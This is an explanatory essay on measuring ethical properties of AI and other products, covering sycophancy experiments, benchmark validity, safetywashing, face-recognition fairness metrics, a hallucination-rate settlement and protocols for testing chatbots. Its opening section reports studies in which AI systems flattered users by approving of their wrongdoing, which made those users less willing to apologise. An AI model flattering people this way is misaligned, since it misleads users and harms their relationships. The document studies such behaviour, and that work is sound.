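A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test that the property should affect. If flattery matters, people who receive it should behave differently afterwards. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being the wrongdoer in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with an AI system about a conflict from their own lives. One version of the system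 approved of users about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other did not.

On a seven-point scale, people who got approval rated themselves more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.04 in the live chat. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When they wrote to the other person, about 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproval. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't weaken the effect.

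This is good evidence that the behaviour the score measures affects people, but it falls short of full predictive validity for two reasons. First, the experiments had no neutral condition because, according to the researchers, participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Second, the experiments compared two versions of a system built for the study, not a range of products. Showing that a product's score predicts harm would require following users of several assistants with different approval rates and checking whether users of the assistants with higher rates apologise less.

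### How existing benchmarks fare

Few benchmarks come with this much evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For 27%, the designers chose at least some of the material because it was easy to get.

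The review's findings on definitions are worse. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and a little under half reported no argument or evidence for their validity. A test can reasonably use a contested definition, since people will probably always disagree about fairness, but it should state which meaning it uses. The review covers benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show whether tests of ethical properties do better or worse than tests of arithmetic.

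Wallach and colleagues criticise two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for being built directly from a loose definition of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they disagreed, the scores mix two constructs in unknown proportions.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes some more obvious failures. In one benchmark for AI agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. The paper also cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities. Of the questions relevant to the law, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, so a company could pass every public benchmark in that collection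 and have no evidence about whether its model does this.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can benefit when a safety benchmark lacks discriminant validity. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company can therefore raise its "safety" score by training a larger model, then advertise the rise as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, which is similar to ethics washing.

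If models' capability and safety scores have a correlation of 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety scores. A buyer who already knew how capable each model was would learn little from its safety score.

A test's correlation with general ability doesn't by itself prove that the test measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach say that two measures may correlate to the extent that the properties they measure are related, and some ethical properties depend on ability. A model with little medical knowledge can't reliably give true answers about medicine, however honest its makers want it to be. Ren and colleagues respond by limiting AI safety research to goals that are empirically separable from general progress. This makes sense for deciding which research to fund, but it suits customers less well, because someone who asks a chatbot about a drug wants a true answer,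 whether it results from safety training or the model's size.

The right comparison depends on the claim. To check "our assistant gives truthful answers", a tester should use the plain score. To check "we put safety first", a tester should compare products of similar ability, or calculate how far a product's score is from the score expected for its ability. If models of a certain ability usually score about 80 on a safety test and one scores 86, only the extra 6 points might reflect special care.

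*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission review of about 110 critical studies, gives safetywashing as another reason to doubt the validity of current tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

### From legal principles to test scores

Laws start from even broader ideas than advertisements do. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the ethical principles of the EU AI Act into technical requirements for language models, and then into benchmarks. Each step leaves something out. The Act mentions seven principles but doesn't define accountability, so the paper starts with six. The table traces parts of five of them.

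| Part of the principle | Technical requirement | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can control and oversee the system | None for a model on its own | None | The whole principle |
| The system respects privacy and data protection rules | The model does not reveal personal data from its training | Give the model a person's name and see whether it supplies, say, their email address | What the company does with customers' conversations |
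| People know when they are dealing with an AI | The model denies being human | 74 yes-or-no scenarios, some of them misleading | Whether the interface tells users who never ask |
| The system avoids discriminatory impacts | The model's judgments do not depend on traits such as sex | See whether its judgment of a person's income changes with their sex | Effects on people in real decisions |
| The system benefits people and the environment | The model does not produce toxic text | Ask the model to continue passages that could lead to toxic text | Long-term effects on individuals and democracy |

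The researchers acknowledge most of these losses. They assumed access to the model alone, so they left out anything that depends on the rest of the product. They found no usable test of whether people can easily correct or reverse what a system does, or whether anyone can explain its answers. As a proxy for interpretability, they measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, which helps a user decide when to rely on an answer but doesn't reveal the reasons for it.

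They then ran the suite on 12 models. All 12 scored 1 on protecting personal data, but the paper attributes this to the tests, which couldn't detect memorised data in any of the models. A company could still truthfully advertise that perfect score. All 12 scored 0 on traceability, because none had a built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-made. A test can't help anyone choose between products that all get the same score.

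The Act requires companies to document what their models can do. COMPL-AI turns this requirement into tests of those capabilities, including general knowledge and computer programming, and averages the results into its transparency score. A model that writes better code therefore counts as more transparent, even if its maker discloses less. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 0.71. The suite is intended for developers assessing their own models rather than as a public ranking. Calling the score "transparency" may do little harm within a company, but it would mislead people in an advertisement.

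Translating legal requirements into tests works best for the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, because the law describes a behaviour that anyone can observe and the test shows whether the model does it. Results depend more on choices that the law does not specify as the principle being tested becomes broader.

### Whether ethics has correct answers

All of this assumes that a tester can say which answers are right. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that this is impossible for ethics as a whole, and that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

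A benchmark compares outputs with a ground truth, the set of answers that its makers treat as correct. People can check whether a photo shows a cat by looking at it, but the ground truth for a moral question would have to be the moral truth. Some philosophers deny that moral truth exists, and those who believe in it don't agree on how to find it. The benchmark's makers therefore have to use something else, usually their own judgment or a majority vote. The score then measures agreement with the people who judged or voted, and calling it a measure of ethics hides this. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values, because people are then more likely to ask whose values they are.

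A common reply is that a tester doesn't need to know the moral truth and can measure conformity to a named standard, or to the company's own claim. The sycophancy study does roughly this. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues say that they didn't aim to define ideal behaviour, which varies between people and cultures, and only describe how often models approve of users compared with human responses. "The assistant sided with the user in half the cases where Reddit voters did not" is a factual statement that remains true even if the voters were wrong.

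One weakness of this reply is that a product can conform perfectly to a bad standard. If a firm accurately advertises that its hiring tool prefers graduates of famous universities, the tool matches the claim but is still arguably unfair. Testing companies against their own claims also rewards those that promise little, and it makes scores hard to compare, since one company may have promised equal error rates and another only "respect". Many standards also contain the disputed terms. The Act uses the terms "unfair biases" and "appropriate" explainability, so a tester who measures conformity to it still has to decide what is unfair or appropriate.

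Still, the reply works for checking advertisements, because testers can take the correct answers from the company's own words. Jacobs and Wallach similarly think that researchers can measure a contested construct, such as fairness, as long as they state which understanding of it they are using.

The reply doesn't justify ranking AI products from most to least ethical. A ranking would require deciding how much weight to give honesty relative to privacy, and no advertisement or standard specifies that.

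LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is also weaker for clear-cut cases. People who disagree about trolley problems can still agree that an assistant shouldn't encourage someone to forge a signature. A tester can use such cases to set a minimum standard that nearly everyone accepts, though meeting it shows only that a product avoids some clear wrongs.

### Who defines the property

If the answer key reflects somebody's values, it matters who wrote it. Branford and Kraft argue that too few people have the power to define these properties. They cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several had too many questions about men and Western places and that elite Western institutions had produced most of the popular ones. Once companies and regulators adopt such a test, people begin to treat its labels as facts about the world, and developers build systems to match those labels.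 Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to call the result a structural injustice, a harm that arises from normal practices even when nobody intends it.

Their best example is toxicity, meaning hateful or abusive language. The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark gives a model the beginning of a text and uses an automatic classifier called Perspective to score what the model writes next. This has become the accepted way to measure toxicity despite the classifier's known biases. COMPL-AI uses the same prompts with a different classifier, so two companies could both quote a "RealToxicityPrompts score" and mean different things by it.

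Knowing whether an elite university or a community wrote a test doesn't show whether it is valid, so an accusation of bias needs the same evidence as any other claim about validity. Involving more people in defining a property won't produce agreement. People of different ages and religions would define flattery differently, for example, so the tester eventually has to choose a definition.

Involving the people a test concerns can reveal errors that its designers can't see, and it takes the least effort before the test is built. Wallach and colleagues recommend doing this while the definition is still open. In their example, a company might use a measure of demeaning text to block such text, and find that it also blocks members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives. Someone from one of those groups could have pointed this out from a one-page definition.

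## Choosing the metric and calculating it

Even after a property is defined, several formulas can usually turn the same observations into a score, and they may rank the same products differently. Face recognition is the best-documented example because NIST has tested it for years and publishes the error rates behind its summary scores. The FTC cited some of these rates against IntelliVision.

### One threshold and two error rates

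Face recognition software converts each photo into a list of numbers and compares the lists from two photos to calculate a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photos as showing the same person. To measure the false match rate, a tester runs the software on many pairs of photos of different people and calculates the share that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below the threshold.

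A company that advertises a false match rate or a false non-match rate should also give the other rate at the same threshold, because raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. For example, a door lock that never opens has a false match rate of zero, but it rejects every authorized user.

The threshold also has to be the same for every group being compared. As NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out, a system usually can't change its threshold according to who is in the photo. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise most academic studies for ignoring this. A researcher who raises the threshold for women until their false match rate equals men's, and then compares false non-matches, will report no gap in false matches, but nobody who buys a face lock gets separate thresholds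 for men and women.

### How NIST measures each group

Developers send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photos it keeps secret. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers overall. NIST then calculates the false match rate for each of 50 groups, formed by combining two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. Because birthplace is only a proxy for ethnicity, NIST chooses countries with little recent immigration from other continents.

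Both people in each pair come from the same group. This makes the test much harder, because algorithms rarely confuse a young man with an old woman. In one set of NIST's results, mix-ups between groups were generally at least ten times rarer than mix-ups within a group. A company that paired strangers at random could truthfully advertise a very low false match rate, but that rate would be a poor guide to how often an impostor who resembles the owner would succeed.

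At a single threshold, a face recognition algorithm's false match rate can vary widely between demographic groups. *Face Recognition*, a talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), gives the rates of an algorithm called innovatrics_011 for men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men born in eastern Europe, and between 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 1,550 for men from several other regions. For Nigerian women over 65, NIST puts it at about 1 in 72. At this threshold, the algorithm would therefore match an impostor to one of these women roughly 300 times as often as to one of the young eastern European men.

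The 2019 study by Grother and colleagues found that such gaps were widespread. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. Their study tested face recognition, whereas Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's sex. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On good photos, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos are at least part of the cause.

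NIST measures false non-matches on lower-quality photos because those errors depend heavily on the camera. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs tall people at an angle. NIST compares airport entry photos with good portraits and reports the rates only by region of birth. Critics have complained that NIST's images are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that false match rates vary between groups even with excellent photos, so poor ones aren't needed to reveal the problem, but it concedes that nobody has fully worked out how poor photos affect false matches.

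The reply is convincing for false matches, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how often a doorbell camera will fail to recognise a dark-skinned owner at night. Measuring that requires photos from the camera itself. NIST also uses a stricter threshold for false non-matches, one that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs overall. Its two tables describe each algorithm at different settings, so a reader can't combine them to describe one lock.

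How much each error matters depends on the use. The owner of a lock can try again after a false non-match, but a false match may let in a burglar. Each search of a database gives the software many chances to make a false match. For many algorithms, the chance of a false alarm is roughly the false match rate multiplied by the number of people in the database, as long as the result is small. NIST gives the example of a casino with photos of 500 known cheats and software with a false match rate of 1 in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms.

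### Reducing many rates to one number

Few buyers will read 50 error rates for each product, so testers summarise them. NIST's table includes three ratios, which divide the worst group's error rate by the best group's rate, by the arithmetic mean of all the groups' rates, and by their geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* rates). It also includes the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In the version that runs from 0 to 1, this is the average gap between two groups' rates, divided by twice the mean rate. Lower is better for all four measures. The international standard on demographic differences in biometrics, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean.

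The choice can decide which product wins. Consider two invented products, X and Y, tested on the same four groups.

| | Product X | Product Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 in the four groups | 1, 2, 4, 32 | 1, 1, 1, 20 | |
| Worst over best | 32 | 20 | Y |
| Worst over arithmetic mean | 32 / 9.75 = 3.3 | 20 / 5.75 = 3.5 | X |
| Worst over geometric mean | 32 / 4 = 8 | 20 / 2.1 = 9.5 | X |
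| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.83 | X |

X scores better than Y on three of the four measures, even though three groups have fewer false matches with Y and the fourth has the same number. X scores well because it makes more mistakes with the two middle groups, which raises the mean and narrows the gap between it and the worst group. A company could therefore improve its scores by making its product worse for the middle groups.

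Worst over best avoids that problem, but it depends on only two groups. *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (Grother, 2022) describes an algorithm, imperial_002, that wrongly matched about 1 in 30 pairs of Chinese women over 65 and 1 in 30,000 pairs of Polish men. Worst over best was about 1,000, but worst over geometric mean was only about 43. If the developer halved the error rate for Polish men and changed nothing else, worst over best would double to 2,000, although nobody would be worse off. With 50 groups, the same improvement would raise worst over geometric mean by less than 2%.

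A best rate of zero causes a worse problem, because worst over best then requires dividing by zero. So does worst over geometric mean, since a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Howard (2022), in a presentation on measures for the ISO standard, listed this as an open question. One workaround is to merge small groups until each has some errors, but this can hide the people with the highest rates. Another is to replace the zero with the highest rate that the sample can't rule out, which the tester can calculate from the number of pairs.

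Some measures subtract error rates instead of dividing them. *Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI)* (2024) describes one, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which combines the largest gap in false match rates with the largest gap in false non-match rates. When false match rates are low, subtracting them gives a small gap that barely affects the result. Product X's false match rates of 1 and 32 per 100,000 differ by only about 0.03 percentage points. With equal weights, a one-percentage-point gap in false non-match rates would count more than 30 times as much, even where a false match is far more dangerous.

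Vendors prefer the measure that suits them. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* reproduces NIST's figures for 25 algorithms and recommends comparing them by the false match rate of the worst group. Paravision's algorithm, paravision_013, had the lowest, at 86 per 100,000. The second lowest was toshiba_008's, at 439, while recognito_001 had 1,878 despite having the lowest overall false non-match rate in the table. The worst-off group was West African women over 65 for every algorithm except Paravision's. The figures date from June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*, so they don't show how these companies' current products perform.

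Another algorithm had the best Gini coefficient, 0.38, but Paravision says that algorithm's overall error rates were much higher, and argues that low errors for everyone matter more than equal errors. The comparison of X and Y supports this, and a buyer worried about impostors would be right to look at the worst rate first. But Paravision picked its measure after the results were public, and compared itself only with the 25 algorithms that had the lowest false non-match rates.

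Its rival Idemia had done something similar in 2022, announcing that its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate because its false match rates were nearly identical across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. A later Idemia algorithm came 21st of the 25 on Paravision's list. Both claims may be true, since they concern different versions and dates, but buyers who saw only one advertisement would get very different impressions depending on which one it was.

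A tester can prevent this kind of selection by naming the measure before seeing any results and publishing every group's rate alongside it. The worst group's rate should come first, since a ratio alone can't show whether a product is safe for anyone. A ratio or a Gini coefficient can follow, to show how unevenly the product's errors are spread across groups.

### When fairness criteria conflict

A face matcher's two error rates don't depend on how many impostors there are. Many other products detect or predict something that is more common in one group than another, such as disease, fraud or loan default. For these products, choosing an error rate also means making a choice about fairness.

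Suppose a company advertises that its screening software works equally well for older and younger patients. A tester tries it on 100 older patients, 50 of whom have the disease, and 100 younger patients, 20 of whom have it.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 50 | 20 |
| Have it, and the software flags them | 40 | 16 |
| Are healthy, but the software flags them | 10 | 4 |
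| Share of cases found | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

The two rows of 80% are calculated correctly, and the company can use them to support its claim. A critic can correctly calculate from the same 200 patients that a healthy older patient is four times as likely as a healthy younger one to get a false alarm, and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy.

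More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the rates are mathematically linked. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the disease, *t* the share of cases the software finds, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. Among *N* people, the software correctly flags *tpN*. Those are a share *v* of all its flags, so it also wrongly flags *tpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* people. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* healthy people gives

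false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

For older patients the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for younger ones it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates have to differ too, unless the software is always right when it flags someone or never finds a case.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements: a given score should mean the same probability in every group, people who have the trait being predicted should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't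 have it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

Improving the software doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. Suppose the company reduces false alarms among older patients until their false positive rate is also 5%, and the software still finds 80% of their cases. About 94% of the flags for older patients would be right, compared with 80% for younger ones. Doctors would have good reason to trust flags for younger patients less, and a younger patient could complain about that.

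The company might reply that the original gap in false alarms wasn't its fault, since it came from the disease being more common among older people. This is true and is a reason not to accuse the developers of prejudice, but it doesn't help the healthy patient who has the biopsy. The reply is also weaker where the base rate is in doubt, as with crime rates based on arrests.

The tester can often choose a metric by asking what happens to people after a mistake. If a flag leads to an accusation or a painful procedure, the false positive rate matters most. If it leads to help, such as an extra check-up, missed cases matter more. The share of flags that are right matters most to the doctor or official who acts on them. A broad claim such as "works equally well for everyone" covers all three, so the tester should report all three with the base rates, and the company can then say which one it meant.

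### How many trials a claim needs

An error rate from a test is only an estimate. Suppose a lock fails to recognise 5 of 500 men and 10 of 500 women. The rate is twice as high for women, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so the true rates may be equal. If the test included 5,000 men and 5,000 women and found the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the tester could report a difference with some confidence.

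Comparing more groups makes it more likely that some will differ by chance. If 50 groups have exactly the same true error rate and a test produces an average of three errors per group, two or three groups will probably have no errors, and one or two will have at least seven. The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's would then be infinite, even though the product treats every group the same. NIST can compare 50 groups because it has millions of photos, but a charity with a few thousand should probably choose four or five groups in advance.

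Measuring very rare errors takes the largest samples. If a product fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the tester can claim only that the rate is below 3 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 470,000 with one.

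Refuting such a claim requires checking far fewer outputs than confirming it. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a tester who checked 100 randomly sampled outputs would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A single confirmed failure in that sample would therefore be strong evidence against the company's claim.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Photos of 1,000 people make 499,500 possible pairs, but these pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 999 of them. Someone with a face that is unusually easy to confuse with others could cause many of the errors. The test therefore contains much less information than 499,500 pairs with no people in common would, and may not support a false match rate below 1 in 100,000, as the rule would suggest.

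The sample must also resemble the people the claim covers. Apple advertises a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, which would take three million independent trials without a false match to support. Grother notes that Apple says the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. This caveat is useful and more than many companies offer, but NIST found demographic differences in other companies' algorithms, so it is reasonable to ask whether the risk also varies among adults of different ages and origins.

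### What Pieces Technologies counted

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. Its website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The two limits are equal, so a reader would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe". WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company over such claims on 18 September 2024.

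Texas called the advertised rate "likely inaccurate". Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement did not resolve this disagreement or establish the true rate.

Pieces had enough output to test. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But a summary can count as a clean trial only after someone has checked it against the patient's record. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician.

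Checkers also miss errors. If they noticed only half of the severe ones, finding none in 300,000 summaries would support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, but not that it is below 1 in 100,000. Software could check summaries faster, but the company would first have to measure how many errors the software misses, using examples that clinicians had already confirmed.

The definition of an error affects the rate even more. The settlement, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, describes hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading". A wrong drug dose clearly fits this definition, but reasonable reviewers might disagree about a summary that leaves out an allergy, because it contains no false sentence yet could badly mislead a doctor. Reviewers would also need to decide whether an error is severe whenever it could harm a patient or only when it did. Counting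 only actual harm would give the software credit when a nurse corrects a wrong dose before anyone acts on it.

The denominator also matters, because "1 per 100,000" could refer to summaries, sentences or individual facts. If a summary contains 20 facts, one severe error per 100,000 facts is one per 5,000 summaries. Across 5.4 million summaries, that would be 1,080 severe errors, compared with 54 if the rate referred to summaries. A hospital would probably want the rate per patient, since a long stay produces many summaries and one bad summary may be enough to cause harm.

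The settlement addressed this ambiguity without setting a rate. According to Kelley Drye, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure is the weaker option, because a company can define its terms precisely and still count badly. But it lets a hospital repeat the count on its own patients, and even a few hundred summaries would be enough to show that a rate is badly wrong.

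## Testing the product that customers use

Hospitals that use Pieces' software can count the errors in summaries they already have, but an outsider who tests a chatbot has to generate the answers first. Those answers can vary with the user, location, subscription and day. Researchers call it black-box testing when the tester sends questions to a product and studies the replies without seeing how the company produces them.

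Anyone with a few accounts and a spreadsheet can test the product that customers use. But the results mean little unless the tester controls the conditions and records them well enough for someone else to repeat the test.

### A protocol for an outside test

Test questions should resemble those that customers ask. Which?, the British consumer organisation, put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, which is wrong for UK residents. A quiz question about whether the law requires British tourists in France to have insurance might have missed this error, because its wording identifies the point to check. Testers can collect realistic questions from forums, advice lines or people in the product's intended audience. The UK's AI Security Institute studied how real users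 ask whether they are talking to an AI, then built *RealityTest*, a test in five languages that covers both text and speech.

A prompt's phrasing matters as much as its topic. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt for testing a chatbot on a false news claim: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. A tester should score these separately, since a chatbot that answers curious users well may still help a propagandist.

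The next step is to write the answer key, with a source and a date for every entry. Official pages can be out of date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Stirling Council's website gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in catered accommodation as £8.86, although it had been £9.95 since June 2025 (*Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure*, 2026). A tester who copied the figure from that page would have marked correct answers wrong. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) treated "ground-truthing" as a separate stage of their method when they tested chatbots' answers about US elections for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*.

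The tester then fixes the account, subscription tier, location, language and settings. New accounts with memory switched off, and a new conversation for each question, stop earlier chats from affecting the answers. The tier should match the claim's audience. For example, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* reports how experts in 15 countries scored the free versions of eight chatbots. But most regular customers don't have blank accounts, so if a company advertises an assistant that "knows you", the tester has to build up some history first.

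Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so testers need to repeat each question. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in five. A one-day test has an 80% chance of missing the error. Asking on ten days reduces that chance to about 11% (0.8^10), if the days are independent. The research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some of its benchmarks and publishes the average score with its uncertainty.

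The tester saves the exact prompt for every answer, the full reply with its links, the date and time, the settings, and any version name the product displays. Missing details can make a result impossible to interpret. Epoch AI suspected that settings explained why one of its scores differed from other published scores for the same model, but it couldn't identify the cause because testers often don't report their prompts or the temperature setting, which controls randomness.

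For scoring, someone removes the product names and shuffles the answers, and two people score each answer separately against written rules. Their percentage agreement can be misleading. Suppose they judge 200 answers, both call 12 misleading and 172 acceptable, and each objects to eight that the other accepts. They agree on 92%. But each objects to only a tenth of the answers, so two people who objected at random at that rate would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa allows for chance:

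κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, the raters agreed on only 12 of the 28 answers that at least one of them objected to, so the rules probably need clearer examples. The tester should publish the kappa calculated before the raters discussed their disagreements, along with a confidence interval for the product's score.

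### The API and the consumer interface

A tester can send questions through the company's API or type them into the website or app. The API makes most of the protocol easier because a program can send the same question hundreds of times, set the temperature, save every answer and, where the company offers it, request a particular dated version of the model. Another researcher can then repeat the test easily.

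An API test can miss what the company adds to the model in the app, including web search and software that decides which model will answer. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published a trial in which several models, tested through APIs, made 39 major errors over five months when answering questions about fake content and false claims online. OpenAI and Google objected that the trial had not tested the products consumers use, and Google said that when it repeated the test on its website, the answers debunked the claims.

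The objection is fair, because Full Fact's trial can't establish an error rate for the companies' own apps. It is still good evidence about the models and about products that other firms build on them in a similar way. Google's retest is weak evidence about its own website, because Google had an interest in the result and ran the test later, so it can't show what the website would have answered on the original day.

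Older evidence suggests that a model's API and chatbot can behave substantially differently. In 2024, Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reported that Claude, when asked about a bribe through the API, said it could not make an ethical judgment, while the chatbot firmly opposed bribes. Anthropic and Meta also told the outlet that their chatbots' election safeguards did not apply to their APIs.

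More recently, Brandlight's *The UI vs API Gap* (2026) compared the brands that chatbots recommend through their interfaces and through their APIs. The two sets of brands overlapped by 6 to 12%, and the top recommendation differed in about six of seven answers. Brandlight attributes the gap to sources, since ChatGPT's interface read 3.5 times as many as its API. Brandlight sells this kind of monitoring, and product recommendations may vary more than medical advice, so these figures justify checking for a gap in other areas but don't show how large it would be.

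Search matters most for recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. The models couldn't have learned the answers in training, so the results depended heavily on what each product found online. In their summary for Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the researchers note that the chatbots also differed in how often they cited the BBC, which restricts AI companies from copying its site. A chatbot whose company respects the restriction will cite the BBC less, however good its search is. A low citation count could therefore reflect respect for publishers' wishes, which some people would consider an ethical strength.

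Products from the same company can differ too. NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots and search engines handled false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false narratives, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A tester should therefore name the exact product, not just the company or model.

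To test an advertised claim about an app, a tester should take the main result from the app itself. A tester who needs the API's larger samples can run some questions through both the API and the app to see how closely the results match. Suppose that 100 questions produce 14 errors that appear only through the API and four only in the app. If the API and the app were equally prone to error, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The API results would then exaggerate the app's errors, and the tester shouldn't present them as the app's score.

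### Full Fact's benchmark

After its trial, Full Fact began a regular benchmark. On its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026. Fact-checkers and data scientists had asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. They tested five models, according to *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, on the trade site Disrupts. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

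The table lists the five criteria and the overall findings that best match each.

| Criterion | What a good answer does | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Makes accurate claims, invents nothing and represents the evidence correctly | Many answers were reliable, but several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere |
| Transparency | Admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion | Models were inconsistent in how they attributed claims to sources |
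| Timeliness | Uses current information and recognises when its knowledge may be old | Some answers gave outdated policies or figures as current |
| Consistency | Stays materially the same over time and across phrasings | There were a handful of clear failures, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer |
| Civic responsibility | Is balanced, doesn't amplify misinformation and helps people take part | No model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions |

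Full Fact describes the results as mixed, which seems right. The chatbots were good at avoiding well-known falsehoods, the kind of error that attracts the most attention. They did worse on details that affect what a person is entitled to. For example, someone in Scotland who gets an accurate description of English rules may act on it without noticing the mistake.

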